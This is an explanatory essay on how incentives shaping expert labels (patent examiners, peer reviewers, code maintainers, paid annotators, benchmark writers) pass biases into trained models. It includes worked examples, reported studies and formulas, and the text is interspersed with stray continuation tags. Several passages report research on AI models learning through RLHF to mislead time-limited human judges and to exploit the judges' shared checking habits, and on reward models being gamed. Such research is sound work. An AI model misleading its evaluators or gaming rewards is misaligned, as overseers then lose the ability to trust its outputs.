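A patent search model takes a patent application and ranks earlier documents by how relevant they seem. The patent-data company Patsnap built one from search reports, in which patent offices sort the documents they cite into categories. An X citation can defeat a claim to novelty or inventiveness on its own, while an A citation only describes the background. In *X-Embedding*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the model on about 2.67 million examples. Each example has text from one application, one X citation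 as the right answer and eight other documents as wrong answers. These are either A citations or documents that an automatic search returned but the report did not list as X citations.

Training reduces this loss:

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s_c/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the model's similarity score for the X citation, and the sum runs over that citation and the wrong answers. The constant τ is 0.1. Reducing the loss pushes the X citation's score up and each wrong answer's score down, in proportion to that wrong answer's share of the sum. A wrong answer that scores 0.1 higher than another is pushed down 2.7 times as strongly.

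This teaches the model to tell a patent that defeats a claim from one that merely covers the same topic. But if a hurried examiner missed a document that would have defeated the claim, and the automatic search returns it, that document can end up among the wrong answers. The more closely it resembles the invention, the more training lowers its score. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their wrong answers may be relevant. Their training ignores any wrong answer that scores more than 0.2 above the X citation, which would remove some missed documents but not those with lower scores.

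The training set includes only applications with at least one X citation, so it leaves out applications that passed because the examiner stopped searching too early.

If examiners missed documents at random, the model could still learn what a damaging document looks like. But a hurried examiner is more likely to miss documents that take longer to find, perhaps because they are in another language or use unusual terms. The model may then learn to rank such documents lower. It is unknown how much this affects Patsnap's model, because the best evidence on time pressure comes from US examiners, while these search reports follow an international convention.

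The model's test can't detect the problem because it uses the same kind of label. A search succeeds if at least one recorded X citation appears in the first 100 results, out of about 300,000 patents. A model therefore gets no credit for ranking first a document that would defeat the patent claim but that the examiner missed. Averaged across languages and types of query, the success rate was 72.1 percent after a first stage of training that used only the patents' own text, and 89.1 percent for the finished model. The gain of 17 points could reflect better searching, closer imitation of examiners, or both.

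Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, treat uncited documents as unlabelled instead of wrong. They trained and tested a model that writes queries on 38,397 Japanese search reports, which record the searchers' queries as well as the documents cited. A query earns credit if it keeps a citation that an earlier query found but returns fewer documents. After five rounds of training, the median citation that the model found was in a set of about 50 documents, compared with 282 for the experts' queries. The model found 88 percent of the citations, and the experts' queries found 97 percent.

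This avoids penalizing the model for finding relevant documents that no searcher cited, but it also doesn't penalize the model when a narrower query drops them.

### Pooling examiner and applicant citations

Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings*, tested 22 models on 113,148 patents about assistive technology. If one patent in the collection cited another, they counted the cited patent as relevant to the first, whether the examiner or the applicant had added the citation. They argue that both examiners and applicants cite prior art that is substantively related to the invention.

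That makes sense for finding related inventions, for example to map a field of technology. It is less suitable for choosing a tool to examine applications, because applicants don't choose their citations to test the claims. A model trained on pooled citations learns a mixture of applicants' and examiners' choices, and the proportions depend on how many citations each group supplied.

In *PatRe*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the complete examination records of 480 patents. In one version, models receive the references that the examiner and the applicant cited and write the examiner's letter. A model's decision counts as correct if it matches the real examiner's. The models tested, mostly small ones, matched it at most 53 percent of the time. Some mismatches may be the examiner's mistakes, since a model is marked wrong if it rejects an application that the examiner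 wrongly allowed.

### Learning from what happened later

A developer can also train a model on what happened after the expert's decision. In *How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, Zheng (2025) trained a model to predict how often later patents would cite an application, using features such as the wording of its claims and its similarity to earlier patents.

Zheng could observe this outcome only for applications that examiners had granted. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the expert's decision determines which items have an outcome to learn from. Suppose that 100 applications have vague claims and 20 of them describe strong inventions, which the examiner can recognise from the drawings. The examiner grants only those 20, and all of them do well. A model trained only on the text and outcomes of the granted applications would learn that applications with vague claims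 always succeed. If it were then used to decide all 100 applications, it would approve the 80 weak ones too.

Zheng tested the model by comparing lenient and strict examiners in the same art unit, who receive similar applications. In Zheng's illustration, each group gets 1,000 applications, and the lenient examiners grant 700 while the strict ones grant 500. The model removes the 200 patents with the lowest predicted quality from the lenient group, which leaves 500 patents in each group, all with known outcomes. In the real data, the lenient examiners' remaining patents received about 26 percent more citations than the strict examiners' patents.

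This method works because the model only removes patents that already have an outcome. It can't show whether the model would recognise good applications that every examiner rejected. The outcome, later citations, also depends on examiners, who add most of the citations on the average patent. A model trained on it therefore partly learns the judgments of later examiners.

Zheng trained a second model on examiners' past decisions and used it in the same way on more recent applications. The patents it kept received about 17 percent more citations than those the strict examiners granted. A model can outperform the people it learned from because averaging over many of them reduces their individual noise. The earlier examiners may also have had more time. Under either explanation, the model could still have the biases the examiners shared. The comparison would also hide any general leniency the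 model had learned, because it had to keep as many patents as the strict examiners had granted.

A model has no concerns about career or pay, but it can learn decisions shaped by those concerns if its labels come from people who have them. Zheng describes algorithms as free of such concerns and of human biases, yet Zheng's own results suggest that the examiners' incentives matter. Judged against the models' predictions, experienced examiners made fewer wrong rejections but more wrong approvals, which Zheng thinks may be because their pay favours approval.

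### Rewarding AI reviewers for matching human scores

AI reviewers read a scientific paper and write a review, usually with a score. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems trained on human reviews. OpenReviewer learned from 79,000 human reviews. CycleReviewer learned to imitate human scores, and its scores then served as the reward for training another model to write papers. RLHF follows the same sequence, so the paper-writing model could learn to exploit reviewers' biases, for example by citing prominent researchers.

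Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, put agreement with human scores directly into the reward:

reward = max(0, 1 − |ŝ − s̄| / κ)

ŝ is the AI reviewer's score, s̄ is the average of the human scores, and κ is the range of the scale, which is 9 for scores from 1 to 10. If the human average is 4 and the AI reviewer gives a 6, it earns 1 − 2/9, or 0.78. It also earns rewards for completing the review properly and for technical depth and specific criticism, which another language model judges.

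The AI reviewer gets the highest reward by copying any bias the human reviewers share. Suppose a paper deserves a 5, but its reviewers give it an average of 5.5 because it cites them. The AI reviewer gets a reward of 1 for scoring the paper 5.5 and only 0.94 for scoring it 5.

Fang and colleagues used the same formula to measure how closely several systems match human scores. They also tested how often the systems found an error that other researchers had planted in each of 115 papers. In the table, the parameter count measures the underlying model's size.

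| System | Parameters | How it learned to review | Match with human scores | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 8 billion | Imitating reviews | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | 8 billion | Imitating reviews | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL | 8 billion | Imitation, then rewards | 0.89 | 17% |
| ProReviewer | 8 billion | Imitation, then rewards | 0.88 | 27% |
| AgentReview | 397 billion | Instructions only | 0.78 | 15% |
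| TreeReview | 397 billion | Instructions only | 0.80 | 19% |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 397 billion | Instructions only | 0.83 | 21% |

The two systems that only imitated reviews matched human scores well but found almost none of the errors. They may have picked up human reviewers' habit of not checking, since only one in 79 reviewers questioned the blatant error in Shah's experiment. But the systems that relied on instructions used a model about 50 times as large, and the comparison doesn't include the small model without training, so size could explain much of the difference.

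A close match with human scores is also less impressive than it looks. If papers' average scores were typically 1.2 points away from 5 (an invented value), a system that gave every paper a 5 without reading it would score 0.87.

Fang and colleagues also ran the ProReviewer method on the large model without training it to review. Its reviews were as good as or better than the trained small model's on all four measures of quality, but its agreement with human scores was lower, at 0.72 compared with 0.88. A developer who chose between the two by agreement with human scores would pick the small model, despite its weaker reviews.

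*REM-CTX* (Taechoyotin and Acuna, 2026) leaves human scores out of the reward. It rewards an AI reviewer for covering aspects such as criticism, praise and methods, and for agreeing with AI-written notes on the submitted paper's figures and novelty. This removes human reviewers' leniency from the target but may introduce other distortions. In the NeurIPS experiment, padding a review raised its coverage rating the most, so rewarding coverage may encourage padding. During training, criticism also tended to fall as agreement with the notes on novelty rose.

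### Training on reviews that a model wrote

Some published reviews contain AI-written text, so a developer who trains on them may be training on another model's judgments. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers*. They first trained a small language model on reviews submitted to the ICLR conference from 2018 to 2023 and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four copies of the model further, varying only the share of the training reviews that it had written (0, 33, 66 or 100 percent). The rest were official reviews.

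Each copy then reviewed 2,000 papers held out of training. To measure variety, the researchers turned each review into a vector that represents its meaning. They calculated the distance between two reviews as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They also measured how widely the reviews of different papers spread around their common centre.

| Generated reviews in training | Reviews giving a 6 | Distance between reviews of the same paper | Spread across papers |
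|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.4% | 0.159 | 0.609 |
| 33% | 43.3% | 0.153 | 0.584 |
| 66% | about 40% | 0.147 | 0.580 |
| 100% | 40.0% | 0.142 | 0.579 |

Most of the change in ratings and spread came with the first third of generated reviews. The distance between reviews of the same paper fell steadily, by about 11 percent in all. Ho and colleagues also calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is higher when a model uses more of the scale. The entropy fell from 2.31 to 2.18, roughly the difference between using five ratings equally often and using four and a half.

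Training on generated reviews also made the model more lenient towards weak papers. When an official reviewer had given a paper a 3, the model trained only on official reviews gave it a 5 or 6 in 54.7 percent of cases, while the model trained only on generated reviews did so in 68.5 percent.

In a second round, Ho and colleagues compared models with and without earlier exposure to generated reviews. When both trained on generated reviews, the one with earlier exposure produced more uniform reviews. When both trained only on official reviews, their reviews were about equally varied, which suggests the effect doesn't have to be permanent.

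The result is good evidence that labels can change a model's judgments, because only the source of the reviews differed in the first round. But the experiment used only one family of models, the distances may partly measure writing style, and more varied reviews are not necessarily better.

Some ICML reviewers blamed their workload for their use of language models. The result also suggests that if busy reviewers submit AI-written reviews and a developer trains on them, the next AI reviewer could become more lenient. Ho and colleagues tested only the last step, and the official reviews they used may already have included some AI-written ones.

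### Confident wording

AI reviewers also respond to how a paper is written. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, with instructions to leave the scientific content unchanged. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words and the confident ones had 0.8.

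Six general-purpose language models then reviewed both versions, and the researchers counted a score above 4.5 as acceptance.

| AI reviewer | Accepted only the confident version | Accepted only the cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GLM4.7 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemma3 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 0.2% | 0.0% |

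The difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone, because an AI reviewer may score the same text differently on another run. Gemini's scores varied the most between runs, which probably explains many of its changed decisions. Gemma3 and Qwen3 VL rarely changed a decision, and only because they accepted nearly every paper. They still scored the confident version higher far more often than the cautious one.

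When the researchers added hedges to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested. Removing emphatic words had a smaller effect. Some of the hedges may have weakened the claims themselves, which would justify a slightly lower score. The cautious versions scored 0.895 on an automatic check of factual consistency with the original, compared with 0.965 for the confident ones.

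### Human labels or general training?

The models may have learned to prefer confident papers from human reviews, if reviewers favour such papers. They may also have learned it from ordinary text, if authors with strong results tend to write more confidently, or from people who rated chatbot answers, if those people preferred confident ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because all six models are general-purpose and no human reviewers scored the rewritten papers.

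General-purpose models also agree with reviewers to some extent without special training on reviews. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had three such models review 300 ICLR papers. All three gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones, but only the human scores separated papers chosen for talks from those chosen for posters. That comparison favours the human reviewers, since conferences use their scores to make these decisions. The models' reviews more often criticised missing comparisons with other methods, while human reviews more often raised the cost of computation. So if a model trained on reviews resembles human reviewers, that training may explain only part of the resemblance.

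None of these studies traces the effect of an expert's deadline, pay or career incentives through the labels to a trained model. Frakes and Wasserman showed that examiners' decisions change when they have less time, and Ho and colleagues showed that a model changes when its labels do. A study of patent examiners' promotions could connect these findings. Researchers could train one copy of a search model on the citations examiners made in the year before a promotion and another on those from the year after, and test both on applications that other experts had searched without a deadline. Both copies would start with the same general training, so that training could not explain a difference between them. The researchers would still have to check that the examiners' applications from the two years were similar.

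### Merge decisions as labels for code

In software projects, a maintainer decides whether to merge a proposed change, which means adding it to the project's code. Many coding benchmarks instead use automatic tests, which can miss much of what a maintainer cares about. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked maintainers about changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. METR found that the maintainers would have refused roughly half, even after adjusting for noise in their decisions. The changes came from AI agents of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to respond to feedback as a human developer would.

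Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built a benchmark that grades code changes by whether a maintainer would merge them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grade combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote. These criteria cover correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's own conventions. Version 2.0, which Cognition released in October 2026, also grades changes by whether a maintainer would merge them.

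A patent examiner who grants a bad patent seldom has to deal with it again, but a maintainer who merges bad code may have to repair it. Maintainers also often lose little by refusing a good change, so they have reason to be strict, especially about large changes that take a long time to review. In the label equation, z(x) could be the length of a change, and b would be negative. A model trained on merge decisions might then learn to avoid long changes even when a problem requires them.

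Whether this counts as bias depends on what the developer wants to measure. Code that is easy to review and maintain is better for the project, so part of a maintainer's caution belongs in q(x). If the developer trains on many projects, a preference for one project's habits may be noise, but a reluctance to review long changes that maintainers share across projects would remain.

Criteria written in advance may avoid some of this bias, because the maintainer who writes them isn't deciding whether to take on a particular piece of work. But that maintainer also won't have to repair the code later, and so has less reason to think about how hard it will be to maintain.

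Merge decisions also produce selective labels. Bugs found in use are a useful check on a maintainer's judgment, but only merged code gets used, so a developer training a model to predict these bugs has no outcomes for refused changes. Zheng's method could help if a project randomly assigned changes to stricter and more lenient maintainers, but maintainers who choose what to review may choose changes they expect to like.

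## Experts paid to label for AI developers

A developer who hires experts can choose the fee, the time allowed, how much of the work to check and what happens when work fails a check, whereas one who trains on patent records has to accept the terms under which the examiners worked. Some developers instead buy labels from companies such as Scale AI and Appen, which then make many of these choices.

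*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) says that labelling currently relies on an honour code or on cumbersome checks by other experts, and that engineers then usually treat the labels as correct. It quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on the labelling platform Outlier and complained that others had "tried to cheat and scam the system", though one anonymous post can't show how common cheating is.

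Outsiders can estimate a patent examiner's incentives because the office's hours, counts and rating rules are public. To estimate a commercial labeller's incentives, they would need to know the fee per item, how long careful work takes, how many items the developer checks and what a labeller loses by failing a check. Coyne surveyed landmark papers on preference training and found that developers often give only partial reasons, or none, for basic choices about how they select, instruct and check labellers. Academic researchers and organisers of public contests disclose more of their terms.

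### When disagreement is an error

A developer needs a standard to check an expert against, and the right standard depends on which of Coyne's three roles the expert has. If the expert's role is to extend the developer's preferences, q(x) in the label equation is whatever the developer would have said, and the developer can overrule any label that differs.

When experts' labels serve as evidence about a fact, the developer may be wrong. For example, if a cardiologist labels a combination of drugs dangerous and the developer's answer key lists it as safe, the developer has a reason to recheck the key. Cutting the cardiologist's pay for disagreeing with the key would give every expert on the project a reason to guess what the developer believes. The labels would then match the key more often but become less accurate.

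Evidence can also concern what a community thinks, for example whether people would find a joke offensive. Coyne recommends recording the percentages for these questions, such as 60 percent yes and 40 percent no in a representative group, because a majority verdict would hide the disagreement.

Labellers with authority are like a "mini-legislature" whose decisions bind the developer to some degree. Coyne argues that they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer has agreed to it. Because the group is setting the standard, neither an answer key nor a test of agreement is a suitable check on its decisions. Incentives can still distort those decisions. For example, a panel member paid a fixed fee may rush through the cases and barely deliberate on the public's behalf.

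The wording of a question helps determine the labeller's role. A labeller asked "Which best fits company policy?" is being asked for the developer's view, while an expert asked whether an answer is true, given what they know, is being asked for evidence. Coyne advises developers to split a task into parts and treat the labels for each part according to the labeller's role. For medical answers, a developer could ask cardiologists about accuracy, trained staff about house style, and a panel of the public about how much risk the model should let a user take.

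### A bonus for passing a check

Liu and colleagues model a labeller who chooses how carefully to work and a company that can't observe the choice. In one version, θ is the share of items that the labeller judges carefully, and the labeller flips a coin for the rest. The company examines n items, estimates θ from them and pays a base wage, plus a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The labeller chooses θ to maximise

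G(pay) − E(θ)

where G is the value of the money to the labeller and E is the cost of the effort. The company gets μ(θ) − pay, where μ is the value of the data. The model assumes that the labeller knows the rule and dislikes uncertain income, and that each further increase in care costs at least as much effort as the last.

If the labeller's care were fixed, checking more items would quickly make the test almost perfect. Suppose a labeller gets 95 percent of items right and needs 90 percent for the bonus. With 100 checked items, this labeller would miss the bonus through bad luck about 1 percent of the time. With 1,000, the chance is less than one in a hundred million.

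But a labeller who expects 1,000 checks knows that 95 percent is more than enough. At 92 percent, the chance of a bonus is still about 99 percent, so the labeller can save some effort and barely reduce that chance. To keep the labeller at 95 percent, the company has to move the pass mark closer to 95, and then some careful labellers will miss the bonus by chance.

Liu and colleagues prove how quickly this problem shrinks. If the company sets the bonus and pass mark so that the labeller chooses the level of care the company wants, the variance of the pass-or-fail result can fall in proportion to

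1 / √(n log n)

They also construct a case in which no bonus rule does better. The company's loss from not being able to see the labeller's effort shrinks at least as fast.

The theorem gives the rate but not the constant in front of it. With that constant set to 1 for illustration, the variance implies the following chance that a sufficiently careful labeller fails.

| Items checked | Variance of the result | Careful labellers who miss the bonus |
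|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.047 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.012 | 1.2% |

Only the ratio between the rows applies to real projects. Ten times as many checks cut the variance to about a quarter, but would have nearly eliminated it if labellers' effort had stayed fixed. Checking more items still helps, but a developer who calculates a sample size as if labellers didn't react to it will expect too much from the test.

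A companion paper, *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares the single bonus with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. Under this second scheme, the company's loss falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so ten times as many checks cut it to a tenth. No other form of contract reduces the loss at a faster rate. One reason is that a labeller paid this way gains from every additional correct answer, rather than only from reaching a pass mark. The auditors in Gujarat received one of three fees depending on their accuracy, which falls between the two schemes.

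Both papers treat a careless label as a coin flip. If rushed experts instead share a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, a check would reveal the habit only on items where the longer answer is wrong.

### Testing planted items

The checks in this theory use planted items, or golden questions. Liu and colleagues conclude that these items should have almost certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They recommend using a few tens of them, or up to a hundred, because labellers can more easily learn to recognise a smaller set.

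To find such items, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to pick the comparisons it predicted with the most confidence. On most of six public datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded human choice for more than 90 percent of the most confident tenth. This method is cheap, but if the reward model learned a bias from earlier labels, some of its most confident choices may reflect that bias, and labellers who share it will earn the bonus. Liu and colleagues suggest having human experts check the candidates before using them.

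They then tried the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for research participants. Each person chose the safer of two AI answers for nine prompts, two of which were planted. The planted items looked like the others for half the participants, but for the rest they also contained an instruction to select a particular answer. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half the base payment by getting both planted items right.

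| Type of planted item | Accuracy on other items, if both planted items right | Accuracy on other items, if at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the rest | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both types of planted item separated more accurate labellers from less accurate ones. The gap between them was 4 points wider for the disguised items, but with 45 people in each group and seven ordinary items per person, that difference could easily be chance. Everyone was offered the same bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the planted items made anyone work harder. The participants also weren't experts, and most experts' work is harder than picking the safer of two answers.

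Developers can also have a senior expert label some of the same items. How much this reveals depends on whether careful people would agree in the first place. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, the probability that labeller and expert agree is

(1 + c·θ) / 2

where c measures how strongly their careful judgments coincide. If c is 0.9, a fully careful labeller agrees with the expert 95 percent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 percent of items agrees 86 percent of the time. If c is 0.2, because most comparisons are close calls, the figures are 60 and 58 percent, which are very hard to tell apart.

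On three of four public datasets, even the best possible test would require inspecting 100 to 500 items per labeller to keep errors at a reasonable level. Liu and colleagues note that a company with enough experts to inspect that much work could have them do the labelling instead, but would then need someone to check their work.

They propose showing labellers some items twice. If a careful labeller's second answer is random with probability δ, the two answers match with probability

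1/2 + θ(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.1, the fully careful labeller repeats their answer 95 percent of the time and the 80 percent careful one 86 percent of the time, even on questions that divide other people. The check therefore suits matters of taste, but it can't detect incentive bias, because someone who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. A labeller who remembers their first answer can also repeat it without rereading the item.

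### Prizes for questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. Its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, asked experts to write questions and answers. They offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). Anyone whose question made it into the exam could also become a co-author of the paper.

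A question went forward only if leading AI models failed it. Other experts then reviewed it, but they didn't have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

The research organisation FutureHouse later audited the biology and chemistry questions, using human reviewers and AI analysis. It found that about 29 percent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the published literature, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In the organisers' own check, experts disagreed with 15.4 percent of answers across the exam and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The 18 percent figure rose to 25 percent when one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. The estimates differ partly because wrong, misleading and disputed answers are different things.

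The prizes gave writers little incentive to double-check their answers. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, which makes the question look hard. If the writer corrected the key, the models might get the question right and it might be eliminated from the competition.

But the filter alone could have produced many errors, even if every writer was honest and careful. Writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 of them stumped the models. If 5 percent of the attempts had a wrong answer (an invented rate), nearly all of those 3,500 questions would pass the filter and make up about 27 percent of the questions that reached the reviewers. Reviewers with five minutes would catch some of them, but probably not the most technical ones.

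The audits give good evidence that many answers were wrong, but they don't show how much the prizes contributed. To find out, the organisers would have had to offer the prizes to a random half of the writers. The filter is also a problem for developers, because selecting items on which an expert and a model disagree finds both the cases where the expert knows more and the cases where the expert made a mistake.

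The organisers also offered a bounty, announced by Scale AI, to the first person to report each major mistake in the questions or answers. This reversed the original incentive, but it still gave nobody a reason to confirm that a question was sound.

The Chinese company Alibaba produced a more thorough revision, described in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Outside experts judged each question and answer, and several AI models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts made the final decisions. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and couldn't establish whether the question and answer were valid for the remaining 689.

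Some of the 1,143 revisions were made because the question was ambiguous or incomplete, not because the answer was wrong. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam than on the original. On the items whose question or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If those items account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the exam.

The gain suggests that the original exam often marked the models' correct answers as wrong. But the reviewers saw the models' answers, and if they favoured those answers when unsure, some of the gain would not reflect a more accurate key. A panel that hadn't seen the models' answers could test this on a sample of the revised questions.

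### Judges with three minutes

In Humanity's Last Exam, experts had a reason to make models look worse than they were, but training models on human approval can make them look better than they are. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with standard methods and asked people to judge their outputs.

In one task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The model argued for one of the answers. In the other task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs.

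The reading task used two reward models. One learned from the preferences of people who use a public chatbot comparison site. The other learned from judgments that people with no time limit made about answers to this kind of question. For programming, the reward was for passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had shown that people checked programs this way.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs that judges approved |
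|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, chatbot users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, untimed judges | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the models' answers, but the answers became barely more correct. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for correctness instead, the answers did become more correct and the models' mistakes misled people far less often, so the flaw was in the reward rather than the training method.

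The experiment's time limits applied to the final judges and not to the labels behind the rewards, so it didn't test hurried labels, though it is sometimes taken as evidence about them. Untimed labels still produced a model that misled people. None of the final judges had unlimited time, so the experiment can't show how many of their errors came from haste. The judges in the reading task used up their three minutes both before and after the model's training, which suggests that they wanted more time.

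A lack of financial incentive doesn't explain the errors either, because judges in the reading task earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one. After the model was trained on the untimed judgments, judges were wrong 58.5 percent of the time. Random errors can't push the rate above 50 percent when there are two options, so the model must have been steering many judges towards the same mistake.

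The programming judges faced a more complicated rule.

| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% (unsure) | $2 | $2 |

If a judge has probability p of being right, claiming certainty pays 1 + 8p dollars on average and claiming 75 percent confidence pays 2 + 2p. Claiming certainty therefore pays more whenever p is above one in six. A judge with no idea whether a program works earns an average of $5 by pretending to be certain and $2 by admitting doubt.

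Wen and colleagues knew that the rule didn't reward honest confidence. They wanted to discourage people from choosing 50 percent, and they warn against reading the answers as true probabilities. A standard quadratic rule does reward honesty, but with the same $9 and $1 at the extremes, it would pay $7 for an answer of 50 percent, which people could give without looking at the program.

The judges don't seem to have tried hard to maximize their pay. After training, they became more likely to call wrong programs correct with 75 percent confidence, but not with 100 percent confidence, which paid best. They may not have done the arithmetic, or may have preferred to be honest.

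These models had about 7 billion parameters, and current ones are far more capable, so the exact figures from 2024 may not hold today. Newer experiments in *Confirmation Bias* and by Shi and colleagues suggest that AI answers can mislead people even without such training, but neither study isolates the effect of the judges' pay.

### Judges who share their mistakes

Methods for scalable oversight, such as debate, are meant to help judges more than a single persuasive argument would. Wen and colleagues observed in 2024 that researchers had tested few of these methods on subtle, misleading errors. Average accuracy also does not show how many of the remaining errors the judges share.

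The programming data allow a rough test of this. If two judges' only common ground is whether a program is correct, the correlation between their verdicts should be

r(judge 1, judge 2) = r(judge 1, truth) × r(judge 2, truth)

The correlation between a judge's verdict and true correctness was 0.49, so the verdicts of two equally good judges should correlate with each other at about 0.24. The actual figure was 0.63, evidently because the judges also agreed about something other than correctness.

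The pilot study suggests that the judges relied on simple tests. They wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided large or complicated inputs. Their verdicts correlated more closely with a score based only on the two simplest tests (0.59) than with true correctness.

Training exploited this shared habit. The trained model's wrong programs could pass every test a judge wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent, yet the judge mistook only the trained model's program for a correct one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely even more on their own simple tests.

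A debate might break this habit if one debater pointed to an input on which the program fails, since the judge could then run it. It would help less with a reading question that depends on interpretation, because the judge would have nothing to run. Researchers could measure the difference by giving some judges a debate and others a single argument, with the same pay and time, and comparing how much more often the judges in each group agree than their accuracy would predict. Varying the pay as well would show whether judges miss the flaw because the argument is persuasive or because the pay doesn't justify the time needed to check it.

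## Tests for incentive bias in an expert-labelled dataset

Suppose an AI company pays 50 doctors to compare answers to medical questions, at $5 per comparison however long it takes. Each doctor judges 200 randomly assigned pairs, which makes 10,000 comparisons. The doctor picks the better answer and scores it from 0 to 100. A score below 70 is a fail, and the doctor then has to write an explanation for no extra money. One answer in each pair is clearly longer, and the doctors choose it 58 percent of the time.

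The company suspects that hurried doctors pick the longer answer because it looks thorough. But longer answers may actually be better, and the 58 percent doesn't show which explanation is right. All the numbers for this dataset are invented, but the calculations work the same way on real data.

### Estimating error rates from agreement

The company has no answer key, so it might start by having several doctors judge the same pairs. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates from such overlaps. They developed the method for patient records, where the patient's true response may be unavailable. It starts with a guess for each item, such as the majority's choice, and then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

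1. Treat the current guesses as the truth, and calculate how often each expert gives each answer when the truth is A and when it is B.
2. Treat those rates as correct, and recalculate the probability that the truth is A or B for each item.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) points out that a simple majority vote implicitly treats all experts as equally reliable. A weighted vote gives more weight to the more reliable experts. Suppose two doctors who are right 70 percent of the time choose A, and a third who is right 95 percent of the time chooses B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the evidence for A is (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4, and the evidence for B is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The probability that B is right is therefore 19/(19 + 5.4), or 78 percent, even though most of the doctors chose A.

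Multiplying the evidence like this is valid only if the experts' errors are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know the right answer, knowing that one doctor made a mistake doesn't help predict whether another will make it too. Under that assumption, the responses of three experts who do better than chance are enough to identify each expert's error rates, according to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026).

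A shared incentive breaks the assumption. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the longer answer is better in 60, has an obvious flaw in 10, and has a flaw that takes 20 minutes to find in the other 30. Three doctors on the flat fee never look that long, so they judge those 30 pairs as if the longer answer were sound. They also make independent mistakes on 10 percent of all pairs. A fourth doctor, on a salary, is right 95 percent of the time on every kind of pair.

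| | True accuracy | Dawid–Skene estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three hurried doctors | 66% | 90% |
| The salaried doctor | 95% | 68% |

The method would reach these estimates with unlimited data. The hurried doctors' answers look exactly like those that 90 percent accurate doctors would give if the longer answer were better 90 percent of the time. When all three choose a longer answer with a hidden flaw and the salaried doctor chooses the shorter one, the method's estimated probability that the three are right is above 99.9 percent.

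Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that this kind of failure can persist however many judges there are. Even when each judge is better than chance, a method that assumes independence can keep getting a constant fraction of items wrong because it treats shared errors as strong evidence. Their method models the correlations between judges, and it did better than older methods on three datasets judged by six AI models. It would not help the company here, because if we take the hurried doctors' view of each pair as the truth, their remaining errors are independent and there is no correlation to model.

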